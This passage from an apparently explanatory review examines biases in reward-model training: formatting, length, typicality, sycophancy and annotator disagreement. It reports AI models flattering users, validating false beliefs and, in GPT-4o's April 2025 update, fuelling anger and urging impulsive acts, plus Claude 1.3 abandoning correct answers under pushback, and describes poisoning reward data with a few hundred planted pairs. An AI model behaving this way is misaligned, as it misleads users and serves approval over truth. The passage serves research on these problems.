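Bharadwaj and colleagues also used rewritten answers as a remedy. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. In these new pairs, only the rejected answers have the feature, which offsets the original data, where answers with the feature were often preferred. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, sometimes with a few hundred ordinary pairs mixed in.

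Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench barely changed. Results varied widely between the features.

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
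| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

After retraining, agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. For the other three features, the interval for the change includes zero, so retraining may have increased agreement, reduced it or had no effect.

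Retraining seems to have overcorrected for sycophancy and structure. Before retraining, the reward models already chose sycophantic answers less often than people did, and chose lists about as often. Retraining lowered both rates because the new pairs contain no example in which a list or an agreeable answer is the preferred answer. Developers should therefore measure people's preferences first and retrain only on features that the reward model overrates.

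Skew can be a misleading target, as the results for length show. Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the models on length, jargon and vagueness together. The models then chose the padded answer in 45.2% of pairs, down from 60.1% and much closer to the 33.7% in which people chose it. But miscalibration on length fell by only 3.6 points, so the models were hardly better at telling when people would want the longer answer.

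### What a few hundred biased pairs can do

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues deliberately introduced a formatting bias into reward model training data. They first removed every answer with bold text or a list from a public preference dataset, trained a reward model on the rest and tested it on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. It chose the version with a list 51% of the time and the version with bold text 57.5% of the time. They then trained new reward models on the same data plus a small number of pairs in which the formatted answer always won.

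| Biased pairs added | List version wins | Bold version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% of the data | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.7% | 77.5% | 88% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is no more than about 100 pairs and 0.7% is no more than about 500. By comparison, flipping 0.7% of the labels at random would only reduce an 80% preference to 79.6%.

The experiment probably overstates the danger for ordinary datasets. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues had removed all the formatted answers, so nothing in the remaining data contradicted the planted pairs. They also made the planted pairs the same way as the test pairs. If a dataset already contains thousands of lists among both chosen and rejected answers, 100 more biased pairs should matter much less. The result is more worrying for rare features, where a handful of annotators could supply nearly all the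 evidence.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues then used a reward model biased towards both formats to train policies offline, where the policy learns from one fixed batch of scored answers, and online, where it keeps writing new answers and receiving scores for them. Bold text and lists became more common with every method, most of all with the online ones. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the online policy used them about as much as the offline policy did after 60,000, and it went on to use them more. The likely reason is that adding a list is much easier than improving an answer's content, so repeated training for higher scores soon leads to more formatting. In an offline test, even the reward model without planted pairs increased the formatting somewhat.

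Deleting all formatted answers from the training data is a crude remedy. It brought the preference for bold text and lists close to 50%, but it meant discarding 57% of the pairs, and accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat questions fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues had more success with a reward model that produces two scores, one for quality and one for format. The two scores together have to predict the labels, while an extra term in the loss,

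$$|\rho(r_{\text{quality}}, n)| - \rho(r_{\text{format}}, n),$$

keeps them apart. Here $n$ is the number of bold words or list items in an answer and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. Minimising the term pushes the quality score's correlation with formatting towards zero and the format score's correlation towards one. After training, the format score can be thrown away. In the best version, the preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 54% and the preference for bold text from 89% to 54.5%, with no loss of accuracy on the harder chat questions.

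The method works for features a program can count, such as bold words and list items, but no simple count measures an assured tone or vagueness. The method also assumes that formatting should never affect the reward. If a user asks for five countries beginning with S, a numbered list may well be the better answer, and this method would stop the reward model from scoring the list higher for its format.

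### Typicality bias and loss of variety

Annotators may also favour wording simply because it is familiar. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias and argue that it helps explain mode collapse, the loss of variety in trained chatbots' responses. In one example, a chatbot tells the same joke about coffee five times out of five. They draw on psychology experiments, which have long found that people like what they have encountered before and that easily processed text seems truer.

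Zhang, Yu and colleagues measure how typical an answer is by the probability that a base model, a language model without any preference training, gives to it. They write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real merit, $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\epsilon$ is noise. If $\alpha$ is above zero, annotators reward typical wording beyond its merit.

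To estimate $\alpha$, they used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result.

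Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. An answer may contain no errors but be clumsy or disorganised, and a base model would probably assign it a lower probability than a clear one. Some of the 0.57 may therefore reflect a sensible preference for clear writing, which a developer would want the reward model to learn.

The link to variety follows from the formula for the best policy. Substituting the biased reward (and leaving out the noise term, which is the same for every answer to a prompt) gives

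$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{(r_{\text{true}} + \alpha \log \pi_0)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}/\beta}$$

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. Training then raises each answer's starting probability to the power $\gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer.

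Suppose a base model tells four equally funny jokes 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and a penalty coefficient of 0.1, $\gamma$ is 6.7. The most common joke then appears 87% of the time, and the rarest about once in 10,000 times.

These numbers are probably much too large. Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a joke of 20 tokens, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 per token corresponds to $0.57/20 = 0.0285$ in the formula. That makes $\gamma$ about 1.3, and the most common joke rises from 40% to only 44%. The effect would be even smaller for longer answers. The bias may be real but too weak to explain why a chatbot tells the same joke every time.

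The proposed remedy changes the prompt and leaves the labels and reward model as they are. Instead of asking for a joke, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. In creative writing, this increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking directly, and it recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. The trained model can evidently still produce less typical answers. But this doesn't show that typicality bias caused the loss of variety, because any cause that left the model able to produce those answers would allow the same recovery.

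Several other causes of mode collapse are plausible. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the penalty for drifting from the starting model can itself turn a majority preference into near-unanimity, even when the labels are accurate. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to pick evenly among options gave the same option more than 94% of the time, and attributes this to training on instructions. Some repetition comes directly from the training texts. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study that traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data. The same paper also cites contrary evidence from a model that kept its variety when trained on example answers but lost it in preference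 training. The 2026 ICML version of *Verbalized Sampling* still gives typicality bias "a central role" in mode collapse, but the evidence better supports calling it one contributor among several.

Loss of variety is not universal either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, September 2026) compared four small chat models with people by calculating how often two independent answers to the same question match. It divided each model's rate by the human rate, so a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, while the fourth was close to the human level. On programming problems, both Qwen models wrote more varied solutions than people, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones.

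Further training on human answers brought both the models that varied too little and those that varied too much closer to human variety. With more than about 3,000 survey responses, every model came within 10% of the human rate. However, Skobelev and colleagues trained their models on what people wrote and did not test training on preferences. They note that causes such as typicality bias persist no matter how many preference labels a developer collects.

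## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and labels that reward agreement

Chatbot users become annotators when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on these clicks to the training of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

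This was sycophancy in a broad sense. Most experiments study a narrower form that is easier to measure, in which a model endorses a user's false belief.

### What OpenAI changed and what it suspected

OpenAI published two accounts of the update within a week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an established part of training. In the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it wrote that the update had introduced an "additional reward signal" based on the same ratings. OpenAI did not explain how it had used the ratings before the update.

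The company confirmed that it had added this signal and had also changed, among other things, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. It was less certain about the cause, but believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

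Adding a new reward signal can reduce the influence of an existing one, even if the existing signal stays the same. For example, if the total reward is the primary reward plus $w$ times a thumbs reward, an answer that corrects the user might score 0.5 higher on the primary reward than an answer that agrees, but 1 lower on the thumbs reward. The correction then has a total reward 0.2 higher when $w = 0.3$, and 0.2 lower when $w = 0.7$. If the policy starts out equally likely to give either answer and the penalty coefficient is 0.1, a fully optimised policy corrects the user 88% of the time with $w = 0.3$ and 12% of the time with $w = 0.7$. OpenAI has not published the reward weights it used.

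The incident can't show that thumbs ratings caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Isolating the effect of the ratings would require training the same model without them and comparing the two, and OpenAI reported no such experiment. The problem may also have started before the April update. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, OpenAI's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The Decoder reports that the version OpenAI restored also had sycophancy problems.

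### What a thumbs-up records

A thumbs-up records that a user was pleased, which may be because the response was correct, or because it was kind, quick or flattering. Users have no rubric, so they judge responses by their own default categories. They also see only one response, and users who asked because they didn't know the answer will have trouble noticing a mistake.

OpenAI knew that pleasing users is different from answering well. It listed "do users like them" as one question to ask about answers, alongside whether they are correct, helpful and safe. It also defended the ratings by arguing that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is plausible, but the problem may be that the model corrected a user who did not want to be corrected.

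Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might reward agreement. A rater may find a supportive answer kinder, even without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the belief and prefer the answer that confirms it. The second reason should matter most when people rate answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT users do.

Suppose that people who hold a misconception prefer the agreeing answer over a correction 80% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 30% of the time. If a tenth of independent annotators hold the misconception, the agreeing answer wins 35% of their comparisons, and a reward model trained on those comparisons would learn to favour the correction. If the users who stated the misconception do the rating, the agreeing answer wins 80%, and the reward model would learn to favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and have not tested it.

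### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. It judged such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Thumbs ratings were also the basis of the new reward signal, and the other two similarly measure whether users like a model. A model that had learned to please people would therefore pass, and the users who tried this one seemed to like it.

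OpenAI's offline evaluations covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results were generally good. Its safety evaluations focused on harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged it.

The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. They knew the Model Spec well, so they were applying something like the intended taxonomy, and some reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. The Decoder reports instead that the team responsible for the model's tone found the candidate too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. By its account, the candidate still did better in the A/B test because users came back more often. In both accounts, OpenAI released the model despite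 its experts' doubts because the data from users looked good. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

### Earlier evidence from preference labels

Researchers at Anthropic had found signs of the same bias in paid annotators' labels two years earlier. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) begins by showing that five AI assistants gave in easily when users challenged their answers. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

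They then looked for a cause in 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated beliefs. A regression estimated how much each feature affected the annotator's choice:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

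Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though assertiveness predicted choices better in some versions of the analysis. With everything else equal, a single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by at most about six percentage points. Policy training can amplify an advantage of this size, as in the earlier example of a 55% share. But annotators also rewarded truthfulness, so an answer that agrees with a false belief is rewarded for agreement and penalized for inaccuracy.

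Anthropic's crowdworkers, like ChatGPT users, judged replies to messages they had written themselves. Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment with independent judges. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The hardest included the belief that waking a sleepwalker is dangerous. For each misconception, a model wrote one answer that argued persuasively for it and another that explained why it was wrong. Five crowdworkers, who were not allowed to look anything up, chose between the two. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

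The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar problem. It usually scored an explanation of the user's mistake above an answer that agreed with the user, but at the hardest level it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. When the alternative was a bare correction such as "That seems wrong to me", the agreeing answer scored higher 95% of the time. The 95% figure is weak evidence that the model favors agreement, because the agreeing answers were full paragraphs, each the best of 4,096 attempts as scored by another reward model. The Claude 2 reward model may have been responding to their detail and polish.

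Optimizing for these rewards had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave increasingly biased feedback on users' favourite arguments and repeated more of their mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest reward (best-of-N sampling), two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. They also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, so preference labels can't be its only source.

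### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues apply their result about which behaviours training amplifies to prompts in which the user signals a false belief. They sort the answers into those that agree ($A = 1$) and those that correct ($A = 0$). If the starting model agrees with probability $p$, full optimisation changes that probability by

$$\Delta p = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

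where $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers, $m_0$ is the same average over its corrections, and $Z$ is the average over all its answers. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$.

When the penalty is strong, agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. A few of the highest-scoring answers can determine the result when the penalty is weak, because the exponential gives them most of the weight.

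In one of the paper's prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time, and 10% of those answers are so warm and encouraging that the reward model scores them highly.

| Answer | Reward | Starting model | After training, $\beta = 1$ | After training, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees warmly | 1 | 2% | 4% | 96% |
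| Agrees plainly | 0 | 18% | 14% | under 0.1% |
| Corrects the user | 0.3 | 80% | 82% | 4% |

The average reward is 0.1 for agreement and 0.3 for correction, so a developer who compared averages would expect training to reduce sycophancy. Training does reduce it at $\beta = 1$, because $m_1$ (1.17) is less than $m_0$ (1.35). But at $\beta = 0.1$, $m_1$ is about 2,204 and $m_0$ about 20, and the policy agrees with the user 96% of the time.

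Counting how often annotators choose agreement can be similarly misleading. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average reward gap between agreeing answers and corrections equals the average log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing answer. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1%. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 = -0.09$, so corrections have the higher average reward.

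Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They had language models write 128 answers to each prompt, half under instructions to support the user and half under instructions to be accurate, and scored the answers with three public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The researchers acknowledge that some of this gap may come from style, since a model told to be supportive probably also sounds more encouraging. In at least one prompt, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there was no false belief to correct.

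The gap predicted the effect of optimisation. As N grew, best-of-N selection produced more sycophantic answers on prompts where the average reward favoured agreement, and fewer on prompts where it favoured correction. This supports the claim that the reward affects behaviour. But the experiment did not vary the annotators' labels, so only the mathematical argument supports the claim that the labels affect the reward.

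When the starting model is confident of the facts, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and there is little agreement to amplify, but strong optimisation can still increase it substantially. With the rewards in the table and $\beta = 0.1$, a model that initially agreed once in 1,000 times would end up agreeing about 10% of the time. A model may also abandon a fact it was confident of once the user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models at different stages of training and found that base models rarely dropped a correct answer when the user objected, while every model with further training sometimes did. If the objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained models dropped answers they were confident in as often as answers they were less sure of. The further training included supervised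 fine-tuning on example answers as well as preference training, so the comparison with base models does not isolate the effect of preference labels.

### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing agreement. It subtracts a penalty from every answer that endorses a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\Big(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big)$$

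In the muscle example, the penalty is zero at $\beta = 1$, because training already reduces agreement. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is $0.1 \times \log(2{,}204/20.1) = 0.47$, which brings agreement back from 96% to the starting model's 20%. The resulting policy is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model. It still agrees with one user in five, because the method prevents training from amplifying sycophancy but does not remove sycophancy that was already there.

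To apply the penalty, a developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which can be implicit or expressed through selective framing. The developer must also know which user beliefs are false, or the penalty will discourage the model from agreeing with people who are right. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar penalty during best-of-N selection.

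OpenAI first addressed its release process, adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks and promising to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish each update's known limitations. For training, OpenAI said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not say whether it would stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

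To train GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. This resembles the agreement penalty, except that the score depends on the developer's own definition of sycophancy. Users can still reward flattery with a thumbs-up, but the sycophancy score now counts against it in training.

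## Annotators who disagree and annotators without a settled preference

Two annotators who both understand the instructions can still choose different answers. They may want different things from a chatbot, such as brevity or detail. Or one of them may have had no preference and picked an answer only because the task required one. The developer sees a split vote either way, but the right response depends on the cause, because the developer can learn something about users from a difference in taste but nothing from a label with no preference behind it.

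*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that most disagreement between annotators comes from differences in taste. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many labels may not express a genuine preference.

### How often annotators disagree

Many preference datasets give only one label per pair, even if several people judged it. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind two such datasets and released them. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. They marked one answer as slightly or significantly better, or called the pair a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of both answers from 1 to 5 in each of about 12,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between the two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant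 one.

Zhang and colleagues define preferences as diverging when annotators disagree about which answer is better and at least one of them has a significant preference. This was true of about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement and that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so a reward model trained on that release did not learn from them.

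These rates alone don't show that annotators have different tastes. Suppose four annotators all prefer the same answer, but each records the wrong one 10% of the time. They would disagree on $1 - 0.9^4 - 0.1^4 = 34\%$ of pairs, and three would disagree on 27%. The calculation ignores ties and the strength of preferences, but it shows that a modest error rate can produce a lot of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues' argument therefore depends on what the annotators disagreed about.

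### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 divisive pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement in four classes. Three of the researchers then applied the list to another 50 pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
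| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. Annotators favour longer answers on average, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. Unclear requests were also a common cause. When asked to "pretend you are a postgresql server" (a kind of database), one model described itself as a server and another displayed a command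 prompt, and both are reasonable readings of the request.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of disagreements involve matters such as complexity, verbosity or unclear requests, and that most reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes.

The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the researchers assigned the causes themselves by reading the answers and did not ask the annotators. When a vote splits between a long answer and a short one, a researcher might attribute the split to length, even if one annotator chose the short answer because the long one contained an error and another chose the long answer without reading to the end. The researchers also did not always agree with each other, with a kappa of about 0.59 for the full set of causes assigned to a pair.

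The analysis also has no comparison group, because Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement only in pairs that had divided annotators. Chatbot answers often differ in length and format, so pairs that everyone agreed on may show these differences just as often. If so, a difference in length would not explain why annotators disagreed.

### Decisive rewards for divisive pairs

Developers usually combine several annotators' labels by majority vote before training, so a pair that split annotators three to one looks the same as a unanimous pair. To see what reward models learn from such data, Zhang and colleagues trained several on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. One, a regression model, learned to predict the helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2. The table shows the average gap between its scores for the two answers in a pair.

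| Annotators' judgements | Average gap in predicted score |
|---|---|
| Agreed that one answer was better | 1.57 |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| All diverging preferences | 1.22 |
| Agreed on a tie | 0.86 |

When annotators strongly disagreed about a pair of answers, the model's score gap between the two was still 85% as large as when they agreed. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry formula. Training on every individual label instead of the combined labels made the models less decisive overall, but they still scored disputed pairs much like agreed ones. A policy trained on such rewards learns to favor one group's taste as strongly as if everyone shared it.

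AI annotators were just as decisive when people disagreed. On MultiPref, an AI annotator picked a winner in 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed and in 76.0% of those where some people significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. It also scored answers to unclear requests higher when they covered several interpretations (an average of 8.48 out of 10) than when they asked for clarification (6.94). A developer who follows OpenAI's written criteria and trains a model to ask for clarification when a request is too confusing could therefore lower the model's scores.

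### Rewards with a spread

A single reward per answer can't distinguish indifference from a divided public. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two answers have equal rewards if everyone finds them equally good, and also if half of the annotators strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore train distributional reward models, which predict a range of rewards for each answer. Their main version works as follows:

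1. For each answer, the model predicts an average reward $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. A large $\sigma$ means that annotators are likely to differ about the answer.
2. The difference between the rewards of answers A and B then follows a normal distribution:

$$r_A - r_B \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\;\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

3. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie. A difference from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything above that is a significant preference for A. The same limits with a minus sign apply to B.
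4. The area under the curve in each band is the predicted share of annotators who will give that label. Training brings the predicted shares closer to the actual ones.
5. To find divisive pairs, the researchers calculate $|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$. A low value means that the averages are close together compared with the spread. They choose the weight $\lambda$ by testing on separate data.

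An annotator who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other, and the correlation $\rho$ accounts for this. $\rho$ depends on how many annotators called the pair a tie, and the model uses it only in training.

Suppose two answers, A and B, have the same average reward, and ignore the correlation. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the model predicts that 92% of annotators will call the pair a tie. If both are 1.5, it predicts that 19% will call it a tie, 24% will significantly prefer A, and 24% will significantly prefer B. A Bradley-Terry model would give each answer an even chance of being preferred in both cases.

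For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues also trained a model that predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5. They treat an answer as divisive if the model predicts that both the lowest and the highest scores are likely.

The table compares these models on two tasks. Accuracy is how often a model gives the higher reward to the answer an annotator chose. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen non-divisive pair, so guessing would score 0.5. For the Bradley-Terry models, the researchers treated a small gap in reward as a sign of disagreement.

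| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Average and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score | | | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model on each dataset improved AUROC by about 0.16. On MultiPref accuracy did not fall, but on HelpSteer2 the best detector was about two points less accurate than the Bradley-Terry models. Detection is still unreliable, since a model with an AUROC of 0.615 ranks a non-divisive pair as more divisive than a divisive one almost four times in ten.

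Zhang and colleagues used the HelpSteer2 model to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a test in which an AI annotator scores answers to real users' requests. They read the 50 prompts the model rated most divisive. For 21 of them, some answers complied and others refused, and eight were unclear requests. They recommend leaving such prompts out of general tests of ability. They did not train a chatbot with the new rewards, so the effect on its behaviour remains unknown.

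The predicted spread also does not show why labels vary, because annotators who guess at random would produce the same large $\sigma$ as annotators with opposite tastes.

### Labels with no preference behind them

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Converse, who asked people the same political questions at different times and found that their answers correlated quite weakly on several issues. Many respondents apparently had no stable opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Psychologists have also found that people often form a preference only when someone asks for one, using whatever comes to mind. For example, people choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate".

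Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to annotation and distinguish four types of response.

| Type | What the annotator does | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a preference | Exclude the label or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the label with caution |
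| Measurement artifact | Misunderstands the task or doesn't read the answer | Correct the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Expresses a real view, which may not be fully settled | Train on the label and preserve differences between people |

They propose four checks to tell these apart. An annotator can rate the same item again later, rate a reworded version, or compare the same two answers in the opposite order. The developer can also check whether an annotator takes a coherent position across items that involve the same value. On a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues count two ratings as consistent if they are within 15 points of each other. They associate changes over time mainly with non-attitudes, and changes after rewording mainly with constructed preferences.

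None of these checks can detect an annotator who consistently applies the wrong definition. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can pass every check because each applies a stable taxonomy, but at least one of those taxonomies differs from the intended one. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups for such cases.

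Annotators without a preference add only noise to the labels if they click at random, but they distort the labels if they all fall back on the same cue, such as length. Constructed preferences can also distort the labels when the same wording influences many annotators in the same direction.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both kinds of response in two datasets. The first was PRISM, which Raj had used to adjust rewards for individual annotators. They found 683 cases in which the same person had rated nearly identical exchanges with a chatbot. In 136 of these (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points. Only 65 of the 136 involved identical answers, and in 44 of those 65 the same model had produced both answers.

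The researchers classified 25 of these 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers call the second case a constructed preference because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

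As in Zhang and colleagues' study, the researchers assigned the types without asking the annotators. They called the changing scores for greetings non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that anyone might hold about a greeting. Given that reasoning, it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. They describe PRISM's scores as holistic ratings of full conversations, so an annotator may have had a reason to score the same words differently in another context.

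The researchers selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency, so these cases don't show how common non-attitudes are. Across all 683 near-identical cases, the two scores in a pair were within 15 points of each other 80% of the time, which suggests most of these ratings were fairly stable.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%. The higher figure seems to come from a much larger set of 43,933 pairs in the paper's appendix, where the overall rate is 54.9%. If the researchers matched those pairs by prompt alone, the set includes different answers to the same prompt. People should score different answers differently, so this figure would be poor evidence of inconsistency.

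### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

The second dataset was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum harm). *PluriHarms* includes many borderline prompts, chosen to provoke disagreement.

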